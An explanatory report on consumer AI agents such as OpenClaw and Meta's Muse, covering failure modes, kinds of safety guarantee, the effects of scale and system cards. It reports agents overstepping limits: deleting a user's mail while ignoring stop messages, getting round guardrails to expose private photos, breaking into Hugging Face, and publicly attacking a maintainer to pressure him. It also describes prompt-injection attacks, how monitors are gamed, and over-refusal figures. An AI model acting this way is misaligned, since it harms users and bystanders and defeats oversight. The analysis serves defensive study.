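# Safety and oversight of consumer AI agents at mass scale: what documentation, permissions, logs and staged rollout can and cannot guarantee

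## Personal AI agents: from one developer's project to a mass product

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person across their accounts, apps and devices, often without step-by-step instructions. For example, a chatbot can suggest a flight, but a personal agent can also log in, pick the seat and pay. Technology companies had talked about such assistants for years, but the idea reached a wide public only in early 2026, when OpenClaw, a free program built by one developer, spread across the internet within weeks. By autumn, Meta, OpenAI and Google all offered personal agents. Meta's product, Muse, had more than 10 million users about six weeks after its launch.

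Personal AI agents read private mail and spend money, so their failures can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer. How they work and how they fail determine what a company can promise about their safety.

### How an agent carries out a request

A personal agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model can't open a web page or send an email on its own, so ordinary software around it does those things. OpenClaw, for instance, contains no new AI model. Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, an early first-hand account, explains that the program takes an existing model, such as Anthropic's Claude, and gives it a memory of earlier work and the ability to run commands and handle files.

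Suppose a man writes to his agent, "Sell my old road bike. I want at least $300 for it." The software first puts together one long text containing the developer's instructions to the model, a list of available tools, some notes from memory (for example, that he works weekdays) and the new message. The model processes this text and produces a tool call, which is a single request to do something outside the model. Here, the model requests a search for what similar bikes have sold for. The software runs the search, adds the results to the text and passes it all back to the model, which produces the next tool call. Most of the mechanism is this loop, which may repeat five times or two hundred.

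To post an ad, the agent needs a marketplace account, so the software opens a browser and uses a login the man gave it. It fills in the form, uploads a photo and publishes the listing at $380. An hour later, a buyer offers $280. The buyer's message goes into the text, the model produces a counter-offer of $320, and the software sends it. Once they agree, the agent finds a free Saturday morning in the calendar, emails the buyer an address, and saves a note that the bike is sold and that the man likes Saturday pick-ups. Months later, when he wants to get rid of a sofa, that note goes back into the text.

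Companies now advertise all the capabilities in this example. Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse*, lists opening a browser, filling out forms and negotiating among Muse's capabilities, and gives selling a car for a better price as an example. Muse also continues longer tasks after the user closes the app.

Two features of the loop matter for safety. One is that the person names a goal and the model fills in the steps. The *Scientific American* writer asked OpenClaw to transcribe some voice memos, and the agent found a transcription program online, downloaded it, installed it and transcribed the memos. He was delighted, but someone else, on a different computer, might not have wanted new software installed when they had asked only for transcripts.

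The model also receives everything as text through the same channel, including the owner's request, the notes from memory and the message from a stranger who wants a cheap bike. It has to infer from the wording and layout which of these count as instructions, and it usually does so correctly.

### Four ways it goes wrong

The simplest failure is that the agent does the task badly. For example, it might drop a zero and list the bike at $38, or book the pick-up for the wrong Saturday. Errors can also be silent, which is worse because the owner still believes the agent is doing the job. Paul, reporting for Reuters on the day Muse launched, described a Meta employee whose agent stopped checking for scarce tickets after about 15 minutes.

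Overreach is an action by the agent that goes beyond its task, with no attacker involved. For example, an agent selling a bike might also sell a helmet it spots in the photo, or give a buyer the owner's private number to speed things up. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* mentions the best-known case, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted data belonging to Summer Yue, a Meta employee, after she had given it access to her email. Paul's report describes another case, from the internal tests of Muse, in which an agent asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party got round its guardrails and exposed the person's private iCloud photos. Overreach can be hard to distinguish from plain error. A workable test is whether the action would have belonged to the task if the agent had done it well. Setting a price is part of selling a bike, so a wrong price is an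 error, but selling the helmet is overreach because the owner never put it up for sale.

Prompt injection does involve an attacker, who plants text in a page, email or file that the model treats as an instruction from its user. In the bicycle example, the attacker could be anyone who answers the advertisement, since the agent has to read the replies. Researchers showed early on that this works on real installations. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) recounts how the researcher Matvey Kukuy emailed a planted instruction to a running copy of OpenClaw, which acted on it immediately.

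Telling the model to ignore strangers would not work for an agent selling a bicycle, because the task consists largely of dealing with them. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes an agent dangerous: access to private data, exposure to content from people its owner has no reason to trust, and the ability to send information out. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) applied that idea to OpenClaw. Selling a bicycle requires all three, because the agent needs the owner's address and calendar, must read buyers' messages, and has to answer them. An agent lacking any one of the three would be of little use for the sale.

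Palo Alto Networks, a security company, added memory as a fourth ingredient. An attack on an agent without memory has to work immediately. If the agent saves what it reads, planted text can stay in its notes and take effect a week later, during an unrelated task. According to the company, OpenClaw stored its user's commands, text from web pages and the output of add-ons in the same way, with no label to show which could be trusted.

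The software around the model can also fail. The program that runs the tool calls, stores the passwords and shows the owner a control panel is ordinary code, which can have bugs and unsafe settings even if the model works correctly. If the control panel is open to the internet, an intruder can operate the agent directly without having to trick it.

Some incidents belong under two of these headings. A malicious add-on, for example, may contain both harmful code and planted text. The four are still worth separating because a remedy for one often does not fix the others. A more capable model should make fewer plain errors, but it will not close an open control panel. A software update can close the panel but may not stop the agent from selling helmets.

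### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, made the first commit to OpenClaw's public code repository on 25 November 2025. Binns calls the program a "weekend project", and Steinberger called it a playground project. It was free and ran on the user's own computer, and people gave it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Some bought a small Mac to run it day and night. One early user, a friend of the *Scientific American* writer, planned to give his agent a prepaid card with $100 on it to see what would happen.

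The program had three names in its first months. It was called Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, until Anthropic raised a trademark concern. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot, because lobsters molt to grow and the logo was a lobster. He didn't like that name, and a few days later he changed it to OpenClaw. Binns reports that scammers used the confusion to launch a fake cryptocurrency under the old name. It reached a value of US$16 million before Steinberger disowned it and the price collapsed.

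The project grew very fast. Palo Alto Networks counted over 85,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code, at the end of January 2026. Binns reported over 140,000 on 3 February. Less than three months after the first entry, Willison (2026) put the total at 196,000, with 10,000 changes to the code from 600 contributors. A star is a bookmark, so these numbers measure interest rather than use. Many people did install the software, though, and the best evidence comes from security researchers who could see their installations from outside.

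The main source here is SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, which reports an internet scan that found tens of thousands of OpenClaw control panels anyone could reach. Press accounts give very different totals. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries on 9 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gave the same number of addresses and 40,214 instances (running copies of the program), and noted that the figure was still rising. HEAL Security reported 42,900 addresses in 82 countries. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gave the highest total ("vibe-coded" software is largely written by AI).

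All of these totals come from the same team. They differ because the team kept counting, and because some writers cite copies of the program while others cite addresses, which several copies can share. The proportion reported as vulnerable also changed, from 63% of installations in early reports to 35.4% on SecurityScorecard's own page, which would be about 15,200 of the 42,900 addresses. Even the lower figure is bad, because many of the vulnerable copies were open to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands on somebody else's machine.

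The team matched 549 of the exposed copies with earlier breach activity, which suggests that intruders had already got into some of those systems. It doesn't prove that they got in through OpenClaw, and exposure alone doesn't show that a system was breached.

According to SiliconANGLE, the cause was a default setting that let OpenClaw's control panel accept connections from any network instead of only from the user's own machine. Someone who followed the standard installation and changed nothing could expose the control panel to the public internet without knowing it.

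An intruder could use OpenClaw to reach whatever its owner had connected, and owners connected a great deal. According to Palo Alto Networks, to work as intended OpenClaw needed passwords, the secret keys that programs use to log in to other services, browser history and cookies, and every file on the computer. Rankiteo's *OpenClaw* adds that some users leaked such keys through their control panels. One weak setting could therefore expose the owner's email, cloud storage and anything else those credentials opened.

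Add-ons were another weakness. OpenClaw users extend their agents with "skills", small packages of instructions and scripts that other people write and share, for jobs such as managing email or trading on financial markets. Palo Alto Networks warned that a skill ran with all the agent's privileges and could write directly to its memory, so a malicious one could steal credentials or send out private conversations. The company sells security products and its article does not count malicious skills, so it is better evidence of what the design allowed than of how often attackers exploited it. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, notes that people open ordinary apps themselves, whereas an OpenClaw agent chooses which skills to use and in what order, and a small mistake in the permissions can grow as one skill feeds another.

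The researchers disagree about what lesson to draw. SecurityScorecard concluded that the immediate danger was exposed infrastructure and the access behind it, not the autonomy that had made headlines. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Goldman that OpenClaw's developers could work hard on its vulnerabilities and still not easily solve the underlying issue, which is that the agent acts on its own. Both views seem right, but about different problems. Bad defaults left tens of thousands of control panels open, and good defaults would fix most of that, but no default setting makes it safe for an agent with someone's passwords to read mail from strangers.

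Shea-Blymyer also thought it was better for this to happen first among hobbyists, because the field would learn a lot before large organisations tried it. He advised the average user to stay away for now.

Three days later, on 15 February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as promising that OpenClaw would continue in a foundation as an open-source project with OpenAI's support. On his blog, steipete, Steinberger wrote that his next mission was to build an agent that "even my mum can use", and that this would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely".

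### Muse and its competitors

Meta released Muse, its own attempt at that product, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Paul reported that Meta had modelled it on OpenClaw. Like OpenClaw, Muse works through a chat window, connects to email, calendars, payments and shopping, remembers what it learns about its user and keeps working in the background. The biggest difference is that OpenClaw users install and configure the program at home, while each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine, an emulated computer, in Meta's cloud. Users therefore do not have to secure a control panel, and Meta becomes responsible for many of the security problems seen with OpenClaw. Cloud hosting does not by itself prevent errors, overreach or prompt injection. For those, Meta relies on other safeguards, including a separate component that checks Muse's actions before they reach the internet.

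Muse is free for basic use, and heavier users can subscribe for $20 or $100 a month. The launch statement describes it as a product for billions of people that requires no technical experience.

Muse quickly gained a large number of users. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 21 October, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that about 25% of them, or some 2.5 million people, used it on any given day. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps, that Muse passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days, which only 11 other apps had done, and that 30% of US users were still using it after seven days. Advertising contributed to this growth, with Muse accounting for an estimated 39%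 of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October.

Shopping is the most common use of Muse. More than a quarter of its users shop with it, and the average purchase is over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe, the payments company, to raise its credit limits. The next most common use is connecting Muse to email and calendars. So the typical user has either given the agent a means of payment or let it read their correspondence, and many have presumably done both.

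Meta's revenue plan fits this pattern. Most people will pay nothing, and businesses will pay a fee on sales that Muse helps bring about. Meta will earn that fee only if the purchase goes through, so a safeguard that makes users stop and think could reduce its income. This doesn't prove anything about how Meta designs its safeguards, but it is a reason to look closely at any that interrupt a purchase.

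Zuckerberg expects Muse to serve billions of people eventually. Meta could reach them through its existing apps, which 3.64 billion people use each day. *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reported the product's expansion to the UK on 24 November, and *Meet Muse* (Meta, 2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December. Anyone aged 18 or over can use it in the EU, according to *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026).

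On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Muse, OpenAI presented its competitor, Dots. Like a Muse agent, each Dot works on a separate cloud computer with its own browser. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, explains that plugins link each Dot to over 4,000 apps. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. At launch, OpenAI was releasing them gradually to Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise customers in eligible markets. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, calls the product consumer-facing, though its first connections outside ChatGPT were to Slack and Microsoft Teams, which are mostly workplace tools. OpenAI had released another agent, ChatGPT Work, in July. It takes on long jobs across a person's apps and files, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* reported that every plan included it in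 the desktop app.

Google's personal agent is Gemini Spark. After a limited start earlier in the year, Google widened access on 24 July to subscribers of its AI Pro plan in the US and of its more expensive AI Ultra plan worldwide, except in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). In early August, Belfiore (2026) wrote in *Gemini Spark* that the agent was available in 160 countries but not yet in Europe. Smaller competitors include Grok Bot, which *Meta Muse引爆个人Agent后，OpenAI发布dots正面迎战* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, names with Muse as the products Dots was meant to compete against.

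Dots and Spark launched to paying subscribers, while Muse launched to everyone. People who pay for an AI subscription have at least sought it out, but a free agent inside WhatsApp also reaches people who have never heard of prompt injection. Restaurants, ticket sellers and private buyers also have to deal with agents, even if they don't use them, and some object. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

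Companies use a fairly standard set of measures to control these agents. They publish model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, test results and limits, and system cards, which describe a whole deployed system, including its tools and safeguards. A permission prompt asks the user to allow or deny a particular action, while a standing permission covers later actions without asking again. A gate is a component outside the model that allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user before it takes effect. An audit log records what the agent did, when, and on whose authority. In a staged rollout, the company releases the product to successively larger groups and can stop or reverse the release between steps. Laws, courts and independent testers add outside pressure, which matters most where a company would otherwise be evaluating its own work.

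## What a safety guarantee can mean, and what scale does to it

All these measures come with promises of different kinds. When Meta launched Muse, it told users that nobody else's agent could reach theirs, that its safety systems would make mistakes much less frequent, and that security researchers had already attacked the product. Any of these claims could be true while the others were false, and different evidence would count against each. One intrusion by another person's agent would disprove the first claim, but one mistake would barely count against the second.

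### Three kinds of guarantee

An enforced property is a guarantee that holds whatever the model outputs, provided named components work correctly. Suppose a payment service gives an agent a card number that can spend at most $300. The model might misread a price or fall for a scam, but the card still can't pay $301. A single payment of $301 would prove the guarantee false, unless a named component had failed, such as through a bug in the payment service. The customer would lose the money either way. A company should name the components in advance, because otherwise it could blame any failure on a part it had never mentioned.

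Enforced properties are also narrow. The card limit would not stop the agent from spending $299 on the wrong bicycle.

A measured rate is a claim that a failure happens no more often than a stated figure under the conditions tested. For example, a company might report that its agent emailed the wrong person in fewer than one in 10,000 test tasks. One misdirected email doesn't disprove this, but further trials under the same conditions would if they produced too many failures for chance to plausibly explain.

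A measured failure rate means little unless we know whether it is per step or per task. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat, who warned that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of completing all 20 without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The same agent could therefore have a 5% failure rate per step and a 64% failure rate per 20-step task.

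The conditions matter just as much, especially when someone is trying to cause the failure. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) considers a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. That might be good enough against random errors. But an attacker can search for inputs that fall in the remaining 1% and use them, so a rate measured in ordinary use can't be assumed to hold under attack.

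The same researchers explain why training a model "never" to do something produces only a measured rate of compliance. Security engineers try to rest a guarantee on a small set of parts that behave the same way every time, called the trusted computing base. A processor, for instance, can block every attempt to run anything stored in memory marked as data. A language model may give different outputs to the same request, and how often it follows a rule depends on the input and the text around it. A guarantee that depends on the model following a rule therefore holds only with some probability, even if the company words it as absolute.

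A process assurance is a claim that someone carried out a step, such as a review or a test. For example, a company might announce that an outside firm spent three weeks attacking its agent before release. The announcement is true as long as the firm did roughly the work described, even if the agent later empties a user's bank account. Such testing can make a product safer by finding faults for the company to fix. How much safer depends on what the testers found and what the company changed, which the assurance alone doesn't cover.

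### Sorting the promises about Muse

Meta's launch statement and its engineering post, Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, contain promises of all three kinds.

| Promise about Muse | Kind | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| No one else's agent can reach a user's virtual machine | Enforced property | One agent reaching another user's machine |
| Muse can use passwords without seeing them | Enforced property | A real password in the text that the model receives |
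| Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval | Enforced property | One request that gets out without passing the Sentinel |
| Mistakes will be "much less frequent" | Measured rate, without a figure | Nothing, until Meta attaches a number and conditions |
| Security researchers tested Muse in a private bug bounty program | Process assurance | Evidence that the program did not take place as described |

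The Sentinel is the separate component that checks Muse's actions. The requirement that every request pass through it is an enforced property, but it doesn't guarantee that the Sentinel approves the right requests. A Sentinel that approved everything would still satisfy the wording of Meta's promise. Meta calls the Sentinel an agent. To the extent that a model makes its decisions, their quality is a measured rate, and the launch statement gives no figure for it.

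Some promises could be either measured rates or enforced properties. Meta writes that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. If Meta had only trained the model to ask, this would be a measured rate. According to Axios, the Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user, so the promise is closer to an enforced property, at least for the two actions Meta names. For other actions, someone or something still has to decide what counts as sensitive.

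The promise that Muse doesn't share conversations with Meta's advertising systems is harder to classify. It concerns Meta's own conduct, and users can't check it from outside. At launch, Meta announced a later version, Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. That would turn much of the promise into an enforced property, because Meta could not read the data there even if it changed its mind. The guarantee would then depend on the encryption and whatever software handles the key.

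Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" and that the engineers designed the system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. Meta opened its bug bounty to the public, with rewards of up to $300,000, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. The bounty gives outsiders a reason to look for faults and report them, but users can't infer from it how often prompt injection succeeds.

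### An instruction is not a limit

A well-known failure of a personal agent shows how easily people mistake one kind of guarantee for another. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. The post had close to 10 million views by early March (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

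Press accounts disagree about what the agent deleted. Goldman wrote that it deleted Yue's entire inbox, while Axios later described files on her Mac. Yue's own posts, which Willison reproduced on the day, are a better source. Her screenshot, as Willison describes it, shows commands run on her email account, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on the agent's "keep list". So the agent seems to have been working through old mail, and "entire inbox" is probably too strong.

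"Confirm before acting" was Yue's shorthand for what she had typed. She had asked the model to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, then added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was far larger. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. By Yue's account, her instruction was lost in the compaction, which left the model with the task of tidying the inbox but no instruction to wait for her approval.

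At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini hosting it and, according to Tom's Hardware, killed the processes there.

OpenClaw did have a stop control. PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue on X explaining that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. Yue had never sent that word on its own, which the magazine's writer found so odd that he wondered whether the story was real. According to its release notes, the next day's version added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the messages that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). The change implies that neither phrase had worked before. The developers evidently took the report seriously, which makes the writer's doubt less persuasive.

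Yue relied on three things, and each was weaker than it looked. Her instruction was only text for the model to process, and it protected her inbox only while it remained in the text being processed. Her weeks of success were an informal measured rate, but only for an inbox small enough to avoid compaction, and she had no particular reason to notice that condition. The stop word was an enforced property because ordinary code recognised it, but the code recognised only certain exact wordings, and she didn't know which.

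Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws a similar lesson from the case. An instruction in ordinary language may not be enforced, and once an agent is running, a human may step in too late. OpenClaw's security documentation likewise describes written guardrails in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, as "soft guidance only". Hard enforcement comes from software settings, such as which tools the agent may use and which commands need approval. By default, though, OpenClaw runs commands on its owner's machine without asking, which its developers describe as an intentional choice for a setup with one trusted owner. The documentation may describe a later version than Yue's, so it doesn't establish what her settings were.

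A mail connection that allowed reading but not deleting would have saved Yue's inbox. Even if the software had lost her instruction and the model had produced the same commands, the mail service would have rejected them. But Yue would then have had to delete the old mail herself, or give the agent more access once she had approved its list. Muse offers this type of choice for email, where users can let the agent read messages but not send them.

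### The arithmetic of scale

Yue tested her agent for weeks and saw nothing wrong. A longer test might not have helped much, because one person's experience is a very small sample. The number of failures to expect follows from a simple formula:

expected failures = users × actions per user × failure rate per action

Suppose an agent takes ten actions a day for each user and one action in a million fails. These are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any real product. One user would see a failure every 100,000 days on average, or about every 274 years. Someone who used the agent daily for 40 years would have roughly a 14% chance of seeing at least one.

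With 10 million users, the same agent would produce about 100 failures a day. With 3.6 billion, roughly the number of people who use Meta's apps each day, it would produce about 36,000 a day, or 13 million a year. The agent is equally reliable in all three cases. To produce only one failure a day among 3.6 billion people, its failure rate would have to fall to one in 36 billion actions.

Muse is still much closer to the middle case. The figures Mark Zuckerberg gave on Meta's October earnings call imply about 2.5 million daily users, which under these assumptions would mean about 25 failures a day.

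A hundred emptied savings accounts would be far more serious than a hundred appointments with the wrong room number, so it makes little sense to give an agent one overall failure rate. A company could accept a fairly high rate for mistakes that people can easily undo and demand a far lower one for those they can't.

The formula also doesn't show how failures cluster. An average of 100 a day could mean 100 unrelated failures every day, or 36,500 on one day of the year and none on the others. A support team could handle 100 a day, but 36,500 in one day might overwhelm the team and the banks and mail providers that have to help repair the damage.

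While the components that enforce a property work, the action they block never succeeds, no matter how often the model fails or how many people use the agent. This makes enforced properties attractive for preventing rare and severe failures. But if a component has a fault, every user who depends on it may lose the protection at the same time.

### From one developer's experiment to a platform

OpenClaw started as one developer's experiment, and its documentation still calls it "both a product and an experiment". Its safeguards assume an owner who configures them, monitors the agent and accepts the risk. A common argument holds that safeguards adequate for such an experiment are inadequate for a product used by billions of people. The thousands of exposed control panels suggest that many hobbyists were not adequately protected either, so the fair comparison is with a careful hobbyist. A platform's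 defenders can object to each of the argument's five premises.

**At the same failure rate, more users mean more failures in total.** People disagree only about whether the total matters. It matters to everyone who has to deal with the consequences, including the company, for which a one-in-a-million accident becomes a daily event. It doesn't affect a user's decision about whether to connect her email, because the risk to her own email is the same whether the agent has ten users or ten million. The benefits also grow with the number of users. Size can help a company improve its product too, because a company that sees 100 similar failures a day can find the pattern and fix the cause if it is looking, while a hobbyist whose agent fails once has no pattern to find.

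**Less expert users.** OpenClaw's documentation advises owners to run a security audit regularly, start with the smallest access that works and treat links and attachments as hostile. It also says that sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands to a closed-off part of the computer, is off by default. Few people would do all this, and Meta advertises Muse as requiring no technical experience. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that "OpenClaw is set up so it shouldn't feel safe for most people." A friendly app lacks the awkward installation that deterred some people who could not have managed OpenClaw's risks.

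The objection is that expertise didn't protect Yue. Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, argued on stage in Barcelona that if Meta's head of AI safety was having problems, everyone should be asking how to delegate to agents in a trusted way. Yue blamed overconfidence after weeks of success. If experts also get this wrong, a platform can do better by not relying on users' expertise. Muse isolates each agent and hides its passwords by default, so users don't have to know how to do either.

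Defaults can't make every decision, though, so someone still has to judge whether the agent should send this email or buy that ticket. Yan gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of agent actions to supervise. In one version of the experiment, participants set rules in advance and could choose to have the system ask them case by case. The simulated agent completed 148 actions that went beyond its task, and participants had approved 133 of them. People might be more careful when their own money or email is at stake, but the result still suggests that a platform can't simply leave the hard decisions to its users.

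**One shared model and one shared update.** OpenClaw owners choose their own models and settings and decide when to update the program. Muse users all depend on Meta's software and its model, Muse Spark. Separate virtual machines stop an intruder in one from moving to the next, but the same fault can still appear in all of them. To continue the illustration, suppose a bad update raises the failure rate from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the company takes six hours to reverse it. Among 10 million users, the agent would produce about 25,000 failures in that time, instead of the usual 25 or so.

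Hobbyists' agents also had failures in common, since a single unsafe default exposed many of the OpenClaw control panels, and many owners presumably used the same few models. These failures were harder to repair because each owner had to install the fix, whereas a platform can repair every copy centrally, often before most users know anything is wrong. A shared platform therefore makes failures larger but repairs faster, and which effect matters more depends on how quickly the company notices the problem. It would probably notice within minutes if an update made the agent crash, but an update that made the agent slightly too willing to share phone numbers could go unnoticed for weeks.

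**Scale increases the rewards for attackers.** Suppose a planted text succeeds against one agent in a thousand. An attacker who tries it on a single hobbyist's agent will almost certainly get nothing, but one who reaches 10 million agents would succeed about 10,000 times. Many of those agents can also spend money. A shared model makes the attack easier to develop, because the attacker can test it on their own account first.

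Attackers also consider how much they can gain from each victim, and a platform can limit that better than a hobbyist can. An OpenClaw machine could hold its owner's passwords, keys and files. Muse keeps credentials where the model can't see them, and Link, the payment service Muse uses, generates a one-time card for purchases. A successful attacker might still misuse the agent's access, but would find less to steal.

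Platforms also have far more staff to defend them. In late June, about two and a half months before the launch, Meta was hiring three founders and other staff of the security startup Virtue AI, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). OpenClaw, by contrast, still relied on a few people to make the important decisions, and the volume of contributions strained the project. Five months in, Steinberger's talk *State of the Claw* reported nearly 2,000 contributors and close to 30,000 proposed changes to the code.

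Scale also makes monitoring easier, because an attack on millions of agents leaves the same traces repeatedly. A patient attacker who picks a few wealthy victims would be harder to spot. Monitoring can also conflict with privacy. If Meta can't read what happens inside an encrypted virtual machine, it will probably find it harder to notice an attack there.

Some people see agent failures as ordinary engineering problems. The opening letter of The Batch's *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (2026) discusses OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It attributes the break-in to buggy sandboxing and monitoring and recommends fixing the bugs. That is the right remedy when an agent does something it should have been unable to do, but it helps less when the user has allowed the harmful action. For example, an agent with permission to delete mail can delete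 the wrong mail even if its sandbox works perfectly. Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that whatever an agent can do at its user's request, it can also do because of a model's mistake or text planted by an attacker.

**Harm to people who never opted in.** In its launch statement, Meta gives the example of Muse remembering the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before it sends out dinner invitations. Those friends may not know that Muse exists, and they shared the information with the user, not with Meta. Their diets might reveal an illness or a religion. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that 3.9 billion Meta users could add information about their friends, family and contacts to the agent's memory, and that these people can't opt out. The warning is about what Muse could collect, not about a reported leak.

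Meta had faced a related complaint two months before the launch. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported on a feature that let people put the likeness of any adult with a public Instagram account into AI images. Critics wanted Meta to ask for consent first instead of leaving people to opt out.

Defenders can reply that these problems didn't begin with platforms. Every address book contains information about people who never agreed to be in it, and hobby agents have harmed bystanders too. In February 2026 Willison described an OpenClaw bot that publicly attacked the reputation of a volunteer who maintained open-source software, apparently to pressure him into accepting its code. Willison added that some readers doubted how independently the bot had acted, since its owner could easily have told it to do this. The volunteer didn't know who the owner was and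 had to appeal for them to come forward, whereas someone harmed by a Muse agent would at least know which company to contact.

Knowing the company's address is useful after harm has happened, but the safeguards meant to prevent it mostly serve the user. The permission prompt lets the host of the dinner party decide whether to send the invitations, and the audit trail shows the host what the agent did. The host can tell Muse to forget a friend's illness, but the friend would first have to find out that Muse has stored it.

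## Model cards and system cards

Most of what the public knows about how often an agent fails comes from documents its developer writes. Their format goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google. They proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should publish a short document with it, in nine parts: basic details such as version and date, intended uses, factors that could affect performance, measures of success, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

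Mitchell and her colleagues wanted developers to break the results down by group, because an average can hide a serious failure. For example, when they did this for a program that detects smiles in photographs, they found that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other people.

A smile detector does one task, and its developer can test it roughly as people will use it. The behavior of the model inside a personal agent depends on which tools it can call, what its memory holds and what its owner has permitted. A system card should cover these as well as the model. Companies use the names loosely, though. Some system cards deal mostly with the model, and Meta calls its documents reports. The first thing to check in any of these documents is which parts of the product were running during the tests.

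### How much a product changes its model

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, covers the model family that now powers the company's personal agent. At the time, the model powered Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Meta ran some tests twice, once on the model alone and once on Meta AI with its instructions, tools and filters switched on.

The safeguards often helped greatly, but they also blocked legitimate work. In one test, users asked for forbidden material that a search tool might find. The model on its own started a search for 18.3% of these requests, compared with 1.1% for Meta AI. On harmless cybersecurity tasks that required tools, the model on its own refused 4.3%, while Meta AI refused between 27% and 35%, depending on the mode.

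Meta AI, the product, did worse than the model alone on one test. Scale AI, an outside company, tested how well each resisted harmful requests and gave the product a risk score of 24.0 and the model 20.3 (lower is better). Meta found that instructions written for a product can undo some of the safeguards' benefit.

A model's failure rate may be higher or lower than that of the product built on it, and only testing the product can show which. The gap is probably wider for a personal agent than for a chatbot, because more of the agent's behaviour comes from outside the model. For example, if an agent sells a bicycle and saves a note about its owner, testing the model alone can't reveal whether that note will lead the agent to give a stranger the owner's address three months later.

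### What developers had disclosed by the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) is the most thorough count of such documents. It covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. All were general-purpose, usable without engineering skills, and either widely used or from a major developer. Twelve were chat products with tools, five worked mainly through a browser, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build agents.

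The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as its release date and emergency stop, using only what was public on 31 December 2025. They tried demonstrations where they could but ran no safety tests. A second researcher checked every entry. The team gave each company four weeks to correct its entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields for each agent concern safety, which makes 240 safety fields in total. The Index found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. The share was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Across all 1,350 fields, 227, or 17%, were blank, so developers were far more willing to describe what their agents could do than to explain how they had checked them.

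Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Capability benchmark scores were published for nine agents, but often without safety results.

Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts two, so the number depends somewhat on what qualifies. System cards from the leading AI companies covered seven agents, but several of those cards dealt with the underlying model. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in just one.

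The Index measures disclosure, so an empty field doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. A company may test carefully and share the results only with customers who sign a contract, which would help explain why the business platforms did poorly.

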